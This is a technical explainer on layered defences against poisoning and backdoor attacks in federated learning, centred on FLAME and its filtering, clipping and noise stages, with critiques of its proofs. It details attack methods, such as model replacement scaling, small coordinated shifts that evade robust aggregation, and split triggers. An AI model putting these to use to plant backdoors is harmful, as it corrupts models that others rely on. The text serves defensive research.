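# Stacked server-side defences in federated learning: how they combine, in what order, and what happens when one stage fails

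## How a server combines client updates, and how malicious clients interfere

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices or organisations holding it. A central server sends the current model to participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the result, and the server merges these results into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the approach at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because the most useful data on a phone, such as photos and everything its owner types, is also the data people least want to upload.

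The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check how a client arrived at its result, and whoever controls a client controls what it sends. Researchers have proposed many defensive steps a server can take between receiving the results and changing the model, such as discarding some results, shrinking others, or replacing the average with a more robust statistic. Each step is a stage, and two or more stages in a fixed sequence make a stack.

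### One round of federated averaging

At the start of each training round *t*, the server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the global model $w_t$, a long list of numbers called parameters. Client *k* trains its copy on its own $n_k$ examples, subtracts $w_t$ from the result, and sends back the difference $\Delta_k$, called its update. The update is a vector, with a direction and a length, in a space that has one dimension per parameter.

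The server then averages the arrows, giving more weight to clients with more data. In the notation of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The sums run over the clients in that round, and η, the server's learning rate, sets how much of the average update the server applies. With η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models.

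Suppose the model has a single parameter and a round has five clients with equal amounts of data. Four are honest and send updates of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The fifth is malicious, and its goal is to move the model by −2 instead. For the average to be −2, the five updates must sum to −10. The honest updates sum to 4, so the malicious client sends −14.

The attacker could have produced any other number the same way. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one client that knows the other updates can make the output any vector it likes. In statistics, a rule's breakdown point is the fraction of bad inputs beyond which an attacker can push its output arbitrarily far, and the mean's breakdown point is zero.

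### What attackers want, and how much noise they make

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy across the board. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour alone and makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers that took cars with racing stripes for birds, and a keyboard model that finished a particular sentence with a word of the attacker's choosing. Backdoors are the harder kind to catch, as Sun and colleagues point out, because a general loss of accuracy shows up in testing while the defender usually has no idea which inputs the attacker picked. (Attacks that try to extract clients' private data also exist, and Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, catalogue them, but they are a different problem.)

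A test of a defence must therefore measure both main-task accuracy, on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) reports a small experiment that shows why both are needed. Ten honest clients each held images of a different handwritten digit, and the malicious clients held images of 1s labelled as 7s. The model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one malicious client and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%, a drop too small to raise suspicion.

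Those attackers only tampered with their training data. A client can also rewrite the update itself, which is a much stronger attack. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who rewrote the updates of 1% of clients did as well as one who only poisoned the data of 20%. Their method, model replacement, applies the −14 trick to a whole network. The attacker trains a backdoored model, subtracts the global model from it, and multiplies the difference by a factor (100 in their case) that cancels the division in averaging. One malicious client in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without hurting the main task. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates largely cancel each other and no longer overwrite the backdoor.

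An update a hundred times longer than necessary is easy to notice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats model replacement as less realistic than a group of clients submitting modest backdoored updates over many rounds. An attacker can also make its update less conspicuous by scaling it only as far as a length check allows, or by adding a term to its training objective that penalises looking abnormal, though the backdoor will be weaker.

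In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) worked out how far a malicious client can shift a value without standing out. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, the attacker can control the median of a parameter if two honest clients send values further out than its own. If honest values follow a bell curve, the attacker can look up the point with 96% of the curve below it (48 out of 50), which is about 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. Every malicious client then sends the value at that point, for every parameter. The attacker can estimate the mean and spread from its own clients' data, without seeing anyone else's. Each value looks ordinary, but shifting a million parameters at once, round after round, damages the model.

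With 20% of clients malicious and a shift of only one standard deviation, plain averaging lost 28% of its unattacked accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A trimmed mean lost 45% and Krum lost 66% (both defences are explained below). Plain averaging lost the least because it dilutes a small false value, while a rule that selects values can use that value undiluted. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because any client can ruin the result by sending an extreme value such as −14.

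Malicious clients can also make an attack harder to detect by dividing it among themselves. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, split a backdoor's trigger, a small pattern of pixels, into four pieces and gave one to each malicious client. The global model responded to the full pattern even though no client had trained on it. Fifty rounds after a one-off attack on a digit classifier, the distributed backdoor still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the usual kind.

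### The single stages

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) classifies defences by whether they remove an update, give it less weight or alter it. The stages below recur in stacks, and the five toy updates (0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −14) illustrate several of them.

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a fixed bound down to that bound and keeps its direction. With a bound of 1.5, the −14 becomes −1.5 and the average comes out at 0.5, which is wrong but tolerable. Clipping depends on harmful updates being long and on the server knowing roughly how long honest updates are. In handwriting experiments by Sun and colleagues, nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor while barely reducing performance on the main task, but a bound of 5 failed to stop it. Clipping is weak against an attacker who trains within the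 bound, and because it leaves direction unchanged, it doesn't remove small hidden perturbations.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean handle each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value (1.0 here), and the trimmed mean drops a set fraction from each end and averages the rest (0.93, after dropping −14 and 1.2). Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved error bounds for both, assuming that all clients draw their data from one distribution. Both methods are vulnerable to small coordinated shifts. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without extra assumptions about the shape of the data, their error also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of a thousand for a million parameters. They can also reduce accuracy when there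 is no attacker. In that setting, a word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained with a median reached 16.2% accuracy, against 19.3% with averaging.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, where each update is treated as a single vector. With one parameter, it is the ordinary median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, showed that a server can approximate it with a few rounds of ordinary averaging, at about three times the communication. It therefore works under secure aggregation, which uses encryption so that the server sees only combined updates, and which rules out most filters. Their error bound holds while malicious clients carry less than half the weight, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − 2θ)², where θ is the malicious share. This factor is about 1.6 when θ is 0.1 and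 25 when θ is 0.4. Their convergence proof also requires every client to have the same kind of data. The distributed backdoor attack of Xie and colleagues succeeded against the geometric median.

Krum scores each client's update by adding up its squared distances to the nearest *n* − *f* − 2 others, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* the number of malicious ones the server wants to tolerate. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours, and Krum picks 1.1, which scores 0.02. The guarantee from Blanchard and colleagues requires 2*f* + 2 < *n* and, again, identically distributed honest updates. If Krum picks a malicious update because it is close to the others, the server adopts it undiluted, so the attacker doesn't need to scale it up. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made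 their backdoor easier to plant. Multi-Krum, a popular variant, averages several low-scoring updates. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

Similarity-based filtering compares the angles between updates. FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, gives less weight to updates that are too similar over time, because they probably come from one attacker running many accounts. This reverses the logic of Krum, which favours updates that are close to one another. FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of malicious clients, but it does need honest clients to differ from each other, and at least one honest client with data for every class. A lone attacker can evade it because no other client sends similar updates, and Xie and colleagues found that splitting the trigger among malicious clients also defeated it. Other designs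 compare updates to a reference. In FLTrust, as Khan and colleagues describe it, the server computes its own update on a small dataset and trusts clients according to how closely their updates match it, so the defence depends on the quality of that dataset.

Noising adds a small random number to every parameter. It comes from differential privacy, which uses larger amounts of noise to hide any single person's contribution. Defenders use it against backdoors in the hope that a backdoor depends on finer adjustments than the main task does. When Sun and colleagues combined mild noise with the clipping bound of 5 that had failed by itself, the backdoor weakened and the main task barely suffered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that when 5% of the clients in a round were malicious, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also ruined the word predictor. Both results could be right,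 because the tests differed. Sun's group had one attacker among 30 clients and let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted images. Noise doesn't help against untargeted attacks, because it cannot move a shifted average back, and too much of it damages the model itself.

In fine-tuning after aggregation, the server trains the merged model a little more on its own clean data. The server may not have such data, since federated learning was invented for cases where the good data is on users' phones. Fine-tuning relies on forgetting, which is also how training by honest clients gradually removes a backdoor. Backdoors with rare triggers should resist it. In the word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, honest training seldom changed the parameters for rare words, and those backdoors lasted. Training on a small clean dataset would seldom change those parameters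 either.

### Honest majorities and unusual clients

Most of these rules compare updates with one another, so they need most of the updates to be honest. If three of the five clients in the toy example send −14, the median is −14 and Krum picks −14, because the honest updates are now the outliers. FoolsGold and the reference-based designs avoid needing an honest majority only by making other assumptions.

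Honest clients also have to be the majority in each round, and the server samples clients at random. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients per round, five or more of the ten will be malicious in about one round in thirty. Over hundreds of rounds, this is almost certain to happen at least once.

Defence is harder when data is heterogeneous, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues took this as a defining feature of federated learning, since the data on one person's phone is not a representative sample of everyone's. Honest updates then differ as well. If the malicious client in the earlier example sends 0.9 instead of −14, Krum gives the honest update of 0.7 a score of 0.13, the worst of the five, and the malicious update a score of only 0.05, so a filter that drops the worst-scoring update drops an honest one.

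Rejecting honest clients because they are unusual can do real harm. In the ten-digit experiment, only one honest client held any 1s, so a server that rejected it would have a model that never learned to read a 1. Bagdasaryan's group argue that a federated server has to accept unusual updates by design, since the reason to train on people's phones is to learn from unusual people. This makes attackers harder to spot. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists skewed data among the things that make poisoning worse and robust aggregation weaker. Skewed data should also help the quiet attack directly, because if the attacker can hide within 1.75 standard deviations, a larger standard deviation lets it shift its update further. Baruch and colleagues saw a mild form of this even with identically distributed data. When every client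 shifted by one standard deviation, accuracy on easy digits fell from 96.1% to 82.4%, but on CIFAR-10, where they expected honest clients to disagree more, it fell from 59.6% to 20.9%.

### Why designers began to combine stages

No single stage handles every attack, from the obvious to the subtle. Clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction. Krum measures distance over the whole update, so a client can hide one wildly wrong parameter among a million good ones. A trimmed mean would catch that parameter, but it checks each parameter separately, not the update as a whole. Stacking the stages means that an attacker who adapts to one check runs into the next. Later designs such as FLAME, which filters, clips and adds noise, follow the same reasoning.

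Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed in 2018, was an early attempt to combine two defences. It runs Krum repeatedly to build a shortlist of *n* − 2*f* updates, then takes a trimmed mean of the shortlist, parameter by parameter. It tolerates just under a quarter of the clients being malicious, instead of just under half. It works against updates with a single wildly wrong parameter. But Baruch and colleagues found that small hidden perturbations made it lose 52% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for its second stage alone. Krum had selected the malicious updates, and because the shortlist was shorter than the original list, attackers who made up about a quarter of the clients could supply nearly half of the updates in the trimmed mean's input.

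## The view that each stage reduces the work of the next

Some defences are designed so that each stage passes on a set of updates that is easier to handle than the set it received, whereas Bulyan's first stage made the second stage's task harder. The last stage in these designs adds noise, and the earlier stages are meant to reduce how much is needed, because strong noise damages the model.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest statement of this view. In its design, the server filters, clips, averages and then adds noise. This developed from a simpler design with no filter.

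### Clipping plus weak noise

In the handwriting experiments of Sun and colleagues, the server clipped each update $\Delta_k$ to a maximum length *M* by replacing it with

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1, \|\Delta_k\| / M)}$$

The server then added Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to every parameter.

In differential privacy, clipping comes before noise is added because the noise needed to hide one person's contribution depends on how large that contribution can get, and clipping sets the maximum. Sun's group kept this order but chose a much smaller amount of noise that worked in practice.

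The attacker in this experiment knew the clipping limit, *M*, and wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. It trained on those 7s while repeatedly pulling its model back to within about *M*/30 of the global model, then multiplied the resulting update by 30 so that it would survive averaging over 30 clients. The update's length was at most *M*, so clipping did not change it. With *M* = 5, the attacker had to fit the backdoor within a distance of only about 0.17 from the global model. The backdoor still worked until the server added noise.

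It is unclear how much noise this took. The paper's text gives a variance of 0.025, which is a standard deviation of about 0.16, but the graph's legend gives a standard deviation of 0.025, about a sixth as large. Sun and colleagues also left open how to choose the bound and the noise level. This is difficult because a server that doesn't know what the backdoor is can't check whether the noise has removed it.

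### FLAME, line by line

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME around the ways a malicious update can look. An update trained heavily on the backdoor points in an unusual direction, and one scaled up to dominate the average is unusually long. A careful attacker can avoid both, but the backdoor will be weaker. FLAME filters out updates that point in unusual directions, clips those that are too long, and adds noise to counter whatever is left. Nguyen and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls its own training can always get past a filter, so they use the filter only to remove the updates that would do the most damage. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients and knows how the defence works.

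A round begins as usual. The server sends out the global model $G_{t-1}$, and client *i* returns its trained model $W_i$. The server then computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\|W_i\| \, \|W_j\|}$$

The cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because multiplying an update by 100 doesn't change its angle to the others. That is true of updates, but the formula in the paper compares whole models, which can give a very different result. If the global model has length 10 and two updates of length 1 are at right angles to each other, the cosine distance between the updates is 1, but the distance between the resulting models is only about 0.01, because both models are mostly the same global model. Anyone reimplementing FLAME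 has to decide whether to compare updates or models.

FLAME feeds the distances into HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and labels everything outside them as outliers. HDBSCAN joins all the clients into a tree using the shortest available links, merges them into groups starting with the shortest link, and keeps the group with the most stable density among those that meet a minimum size. FLAME sets that minimum at *n*/2 + 1, or 51 of 100 clients. Two separate groups can't both be that large, so the server gets one majority cluster and rejects every client outside it.

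Earlier filters often used K-means to sort clients into a fixed number of groups, typically two, and rejected the smaller group. This throws out honest clients even when nobody is attacking. Attackers can also fool it easily by having some malicious clients send random updates as decoys. The decoys fill one group, which leaves the backdoored updates in the other group with the honest ones. FLAME can treat both the decoys and the backdoored updates as outliers.

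Next comes the clipping bound. The server measures how far each client moved, $e_i = \|W_i - G_{t-1}\|$, and takes the median of these lengths as the bound $S_t$. It includes the clients it has just rejected, so that a filter that wrongly throws out honest clients can't distort the bound. The bound also has to follow the training, since honest updates get shorter as the model converges. The server clips each admitted model,

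$$W_i^c = G_{t-1} + (W_i - G_{t-1}) \cdot \min(1, S_t / e_i)$$

and averages the results. Every client gets the same weight, because a malicious client could lie about how much data it has.

Nguyen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe this bound as one that the attacker can't influence. With an honest majority, the median can't exceed the length of the longest honest update, but the attacker can move it within the honest range. If 40 of 100 clients send enormous updates, the median shifts from the middle of the 60 honest lengths to about the 50th shortest.

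Finally, the server adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the average, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where ε and δ are the parameters of differential privacy, explained below. Clients start the next round from the noised model.

In the toy round from earlier, with updates of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −14, the filter removes the malicious update because it points the opposite way from the other four. The median of the five lengths is 1.1, so clipping shrinks 1.2 to 1.1 and the average is 0.975. With λ = 0.001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.001. If the attacker sends +14 instead, the update points the same way as the others and passes the filter, but clipping cuts it to 1.1. The average is then 1.0, the same as the plain average of the four honest updates.

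The filter has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a version with two servers that don't share information. Each server holds half of every update in scrambled form, and the two compute the stages jointly. One round with their largest model and 100 clients took about six hours of server time. They consider this tolerable for phones, which are often offline.

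### Why less noise should be enough

A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set *R* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2) \in R] + \delta$$

When ε and δ are small, an observer who sees the output can hardly tell which dataset produced it. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to poisoning by comparing a clean dataset with one that contains the attacker's examples. If training would produce much the same model from either, the attacker's examples had no effect and there is no backdoor.

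The necessary noise is proportional to the sensitivity Δ, the furthest that the output can move when the data changes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that updates with unusual directions or great lengths can move the model furthest, so when the earlier stages remove the first kind and shrink the second, the sensitivity falls and less noise is needed. Those stages catch strong backdoors, and any backdoor subtle enough to get through them is weak enough for mild noise to erase.

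Comparing FLAME with clipping and noise alone supports this. Against constrain-and-scale, an attack from Bagdasaryan's group that trains the backdoored model to look normal, both defences cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0%. But main-task accuracy was 78.9% without the filter and 91.9% with FLAME, against 92.2% with no attack and no defence. On network traffic from household devices, clipping and noise left attack success at 14.8% and accuracy at 82.3%, while the figures with FLAME were 0% and 99.8%. FLAME reduced accuracy more under other attacks. Against an edge-case attack, which plants its backdoor in unusual inputs, it cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

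Nguyen and colleagues then tested the noise argument on a model that detects intrusions in the same kind of network traffic. Each round had 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. The attackers wanted the model to accept traffic from Mirai, malware that hijacks such devices, as normal. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then main-task accuracy, in per cent.

| Stages before the noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.08 | σ = 0.10 |
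|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / 100.0 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0.0 / 54.2 |
| Filter | 0.0 / 80.5 | 0.0 / 66.7 | 0.0 / 66.1 |
| Filter and clipping | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removes the backdoor only at a level of 0.10, which leaves the model barely usable. When the other two stages run first, a level of 0.01 is enough and accuracy is perfect. This is a strong practical argument for stacking the defences.

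This result is weaker as a test of the theory. With the filter in place, the backdoor is already gone at 0.01, the smallest noise level in the table, and it might have been gone with no noise at all. In a separate test on this kind of traffic, the filter admitted only honest updates. If that happened here too, the noise had nothing left to remove. The theory predicts that backdoors that get past the filter are easier to erase, so testing it requires some backdoors to get past.

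The table also doesn't show that clipping lowers the noise required, because with the filter but no clipping, attack success is already 0% at the lowest noise setting. Clipping does raise accuracy: at σ = 0.01, adding the filter lowered accuracy by almost 20 points and adding clipping restored all of it, with the same noise throughout. Perhaps the filter discarded honest clients with unusual traffic and a few long updates then dominated the average. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the result, and they didn't test clipping and noise without the filter in this comparison.

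### When the filter fails

An experiment in which the filter catches almost no clients provides a better test. In the usual attack, all malicious clients mix the same share of poisoned examples into their data, so their updates group together, and clustering can detect the gap between them and the honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues closed this gap by giving each of 80 malicious clients, out of 200 in total, a random share of poisoned data between 5% and 20%. The malicious updates then ranged from nearly honest to clearly backdoored, which joined the two clusters.

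The attack's success rate fell from 100% with the filter alone to 0% with the full stack, which had a main-task accuracy of 100%.

In the full stack, 5.68% of the clients that the filter rejected were malicious, and 33.33% of those it admitted were honest. Nguyen and colleagues call these figures the "true positive rate" and "true negative rate", but a true positive rate is normally the share of malicious clients that a filter catches. Their figure is what statisticians call precision.

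These two percentages and the totals imply that the filter rejected about 88 clients, of whom about five were malicious and 83 honest. It admitted about 112, of whom about 75 were malicious. Attackers therefore made up 40% of all clients but 67% of those admitted. The filter had eliminated the honest majority it was meant to protect, much as Krum did inside Bulyan, but clipping and noise still stopped the backdoor.

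This result is impressive, but it doesn't fit the view that each stage reduces the work of the next, because the filter added to the work. The experiment supports the simpler claim that a later stage can make up for an earlier one that fails. Nguyen and colleagues explain the result by the attacker's dilemma, in which updates tuned to look honest have less impact, which noise then averages out. But the same kind of updates achieved 100% success against the filter alone, so they were not weak. It would help to know whether clipping or noise made up for the filter's failure, and whether the two would have done as well without the filter. The experiment also covers only one dataset, an easy one on which an undefended model scores 100%.

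The filter is less precise than the headline results suggest, even when the attack does not specially try to blend in. Against constrain-and-scale, its precision was 59.5% on the network traffic, 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.2% on the Reddit posts used for word prediction. More than three in four of the clients it rejected on CIFAR-10 and Reddit were therefore honest. About 14% of the clients it admitted on CIFAR-10 were malicious, and the other stages dealt with them. The filter does much better when the attackers stand out. When 40 of 100 clients planted up to eight different backdoors between them, it rejected 42 clients, including all 40 attackers.

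Rejecting so many honest clients did little visible harm to average accuracy. In a trial with no attackers, training needed 1.67 extra rounds on average to come within 1% of the undefended accuracy. But the harm to clients with unusual data would hardly show up in overall accuracy.

Skewed data can also make the filter fail. When Nguyen and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 client images mostly from one class, the filter stopped detecting the malicious updates. Attack success stayed at 0%, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0% as the skew increased. They attribute the drop to extra noise, which they say FLAME adds automatically when the filter misses malicious updates. The published algorithm doesn't do this, because its noise depends on λ, which is fixed, and on the median length of all the updates, including those the filter rejects. A filter failure doesn't raise the noise by itself,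 though skewed data may well do so by making honest updates longer.

Filtering and clipping may reduce the noise the server needs, but the server has to set the noise factor beforehand, on the assumption that they will work. If the filter fails in a round, the server needs more noise but doesn't add it.

### The same three stages with fixed settings

Stacking a filter, clipping and noise does not guarantee an effective defence. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple combination on CIFAR-10, with K-means as the filter, a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. The attack succeeded 51.9% of the time and main-task accuracy was 60.24%. With FLAME in the same setting, the attack success rate was 0% and main-task accuracy was 89.87%.

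The obvious stack used the same kinds of stage as FLAME in the same order, but it let half of the attack through and left the model about 30 points less accurate than FLAME did. The settings made the difference, but the experiment changed all of them at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The noise is a likely cause of the lost accuracy, because relative to the clipping bound it was ten times as strong as FLAME's (λ = 0.001 for images). The filter or the bound more likely explains why the backdoor survived, since extra noise should have weakened the backdoor too.

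In separate tests on the network traffic, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the attack but drove main-task accuracy to 0%. A fixed bound of 10 let the attack succeed every time once poisoned examples made up at least 35% of the malicious clients' data. FLAME's median bound kept attack success at 0% throughout, with high accuracy. A fixed bound that suits the early rounds will also be too loose later, when honest updates have shrunk. The median bound is FLAME's clearest advance on the earlier defence by Sun and colleagues, who had to pick their bound by trial.

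FLAME adjusts the noise from round to round within a task, but somebody still has to choose the noise factor λ for each new task. Raising λ lowers both attack success and accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.001 for images and text but 0.01 for network traffic.

### Attacks that claimed to break it

Each stage of FLAME can stop attacks that another misses, so an attack that beats one stage hasn't necessarily beaten the whole defence. Nguyen and colleagues make this argument in an extended version of their paper, written after two other groups reported getting past FLAME. One group, which studied backdoors in models that work on networks of linked data, had implemented only the clustering stage, and corrected its claim when Nguyen's group contacted it. The relevant component of the other group's attack framework, 3DFed, keeps updates short enough to avoid clipping. Nguyen and colleagues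 object that the clipping bound changes every round, so no fixed setting of the attack is guaranteed to keep updates under it, and that 3DFed does not account for the clustering or the noise. They reran the attack with the 3DFed group's own code, and FLAME stopped it on every dataset in the original experiments.

These replies are fair, but they show only that two attacks ignored parts of the stack, not that the stack resists an attacker that accounts for all of it. Nguyen and colleagues did run some adaptive attacks, including the one with blended updates and another in which attackers added noise to disguise their models, but these were fairly simple. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), Fenaux, Wang and colleagues report that a much better-informed attacker, which sees every honest update before sending its own, reached 55.61% success against FLAME with only two malicious clients out of 20. Testing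 conditions also matter. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, exposed failures in leading defences under realistic client participation.

### How far the proof reaches

FLAME also comes with a proof that its noise removes backdoors. The proof builds on *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, in which Du, Jia and Song (2019) found that centralised training with differential privacy kept a backdoor's success rate below 0.5% in every case they tried. Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a theorem that a model with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, obtained by adding noise of the size given above, is free of backdoors. The theorem is partly true by definition, because they define "backdoor-free" as having enough privacy. The substantive claim is about how much noise is enough, and the argument for it has problems at several points.

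One is the claim that filtering and clipping lower the sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues prove it only for linear models, in which the output for an input *x* is

$$f(w; x) = w \cdot x = |w| \, |x| \cos\theta$$

An attacker who changes the length of *w* or the angle θ changes the output, and the paper concludes from this that long or oddly angled backdoored models have high sensitivity. But the paper defines sensitivity as how far the result of training moves when the data changes, while the formula describes how a finished model responds to an input. The angles also differ, because θ is between the model and an input, while the filter measures angles between clients' models. The conclusion is still plausible, but the proof gives no figure for how much the sensitivity falls, so it doesn't establish how much the earlier stages reduce the noise needed.

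Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had a proof for deep networks, even in centralised training, and they rely on experiments instead. Later work on guarantees of this kind includes *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

The privacy parameter ε is a bigger problem. FLAME uses ε = 395 for network traffic, 3705 for images and 4191 for text. The definition uses $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $e^{3705}$ is about $10^{1609}$. For images, the guarantee therefore allows an outcome to be up to $10^{1609}$ times as likely with the poisoned data as with the clean data, plus δ, which rules out essentially nothing. A backdoored model with one chance in $10^{1000}$ of arising from clean data could be certain to arise from poisoned data without violating the guarantee.

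Even that guarantee doesn't follow from the formula for λ. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) states the formula as a theorem for ε between 0 and 1, and shows that noise can't keep shrinking in proportion to 1/ε outside a bounded range. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the formula doesn't provide the stated level of privacy when ε is large, and lists many papers that had used it for such values.

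It fails here because the noise is too small. With λ = 0.001, the noise has a standard deviation of one thousandth of $S_t$, which the derivation treats as the sensitivity. The clean and poisoned models could then lie a thousand standard deviations apart, and any observer could distinguish them. Averaging narrows this gap, but not enough. If the server admits 60 clients, a single clipped update can still shift the average by as much as $S_t/60$, or about 17 standard deviations.

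The last difficulty is the number of clients. The derivation imagines adding noise to each client's model separately, in proportion to that client's sensitivity $\Delta_i$, and then averaging. The variance of the noise in the average is

$$\sigma_G^2 = \lambda^2 \cdot \frac{\Delta_1^2 + \dots + \Delta_n^2}{n^2}$$

Nguyen and colleagues then replace the fraction with $S_t^2$. If every client's sensitivity equals the clipping bound, the numerator is $nS_t^2$, and dividing by $n^2$ leaves $S_t^2/n$. The approximation is therefore too large by a factor of *n* in the variance, or √*n* in the standard deviation. With 100 clients, FLAME adds ten times as much noise as its derivation requires. The error may come from an earlier line of the proof, which divides by *n* instead of $n^2$. Dividing by *n* would make the substitution exact.

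The excess noise lowers accuracy somewhat, but the smaller amount would probably be too little. The proof assumes without argument that if every client's model is free of backdoors after noising, their average is too. But averaging shrinks independent noise because the random errors partly cancel, and it shrinks a backdoor less when many clients push in the same direction. If 40 of 100 clients share a backdoor, the average keeps 40% of their push but only 10% of the noise. Noise that hides the backdoor in each model could therefore leave it exposed in the average. The accidental factor of √*n* happens to counteract this.

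That leaves the experimental finding that weak noise after filtering and clipping often removes backdoors. The noise is weak along any single direction, but it is large in total. FLAME's CIFAR-10 network has about 2.7 million parameters, and independent noise of $0.001 S_t$ on each adds up to a vector about $1.6 S_t$ long, longer than any update the server lets through. Along any single direction, including the backdoor's, the noise typically moves the model by only about $0.001 S_t$, so it can't be cancelling the backdoor directly. If it works, it is presumably because disturbing millions of parameters at once damages the backdoor but not the main task, which was also the hope behind the forerunner.

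The amount of disturbance needed depends on the model, the data and the backdoor, and the server doesn't know the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues write that the server can set ε from the size of the model and the median size of the clients' datasets, but they give no formula. The server would also have to get the dataset sizes from the clients, and it can't trust the sizes they report when it weights the average. Using the median offers some protection against false reports if most clients are honest.

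## The view that a combination must be proved robust

FLAME's designers built a stack that worked in tests and then looked for a proof. Other researchers first define what it means for a server's final output to be robust, and then ask which stages the server can combine without losing that property.

Bulyan, a 2018 design that takes a trimmed mean after Krum-style selection, already came with a proof. To tolerate *f* malicious clients, it needs a total of *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 clients, or at least 19 when four are malicious. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards 2*f* of the *n* − 2*f* shortlisted values, which leaves three to average when *n* = 4*f* + 3. But the proof assumed that all clients draw their data from one distribution, and it provided no common scale for comparing Bulyan with other combinations.

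### A single number for robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed such a scale. Suppose the server receives *n* vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, of which up to *f* are malicious. Pick any *n* − *f* of them, call this set *S*, and write $\bar{x}_S$ for their mean. An aggregation rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust if

$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

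for every possible set of vectors and every choice of *S*. The left side is the squared error of the rule's output, if *S* is the honest group. The right side is κ times the variance of that group. The inequality has to hold for every *S* because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

In the earlier toy round, the honest updates 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.035. The trimmed mean is 0.93, a squared error of about 0.0044, or 0.13 times the variance. To be (1, κ)-robust, a rule must keep this ratio below κ whatever the fifth client and the honest clients send.

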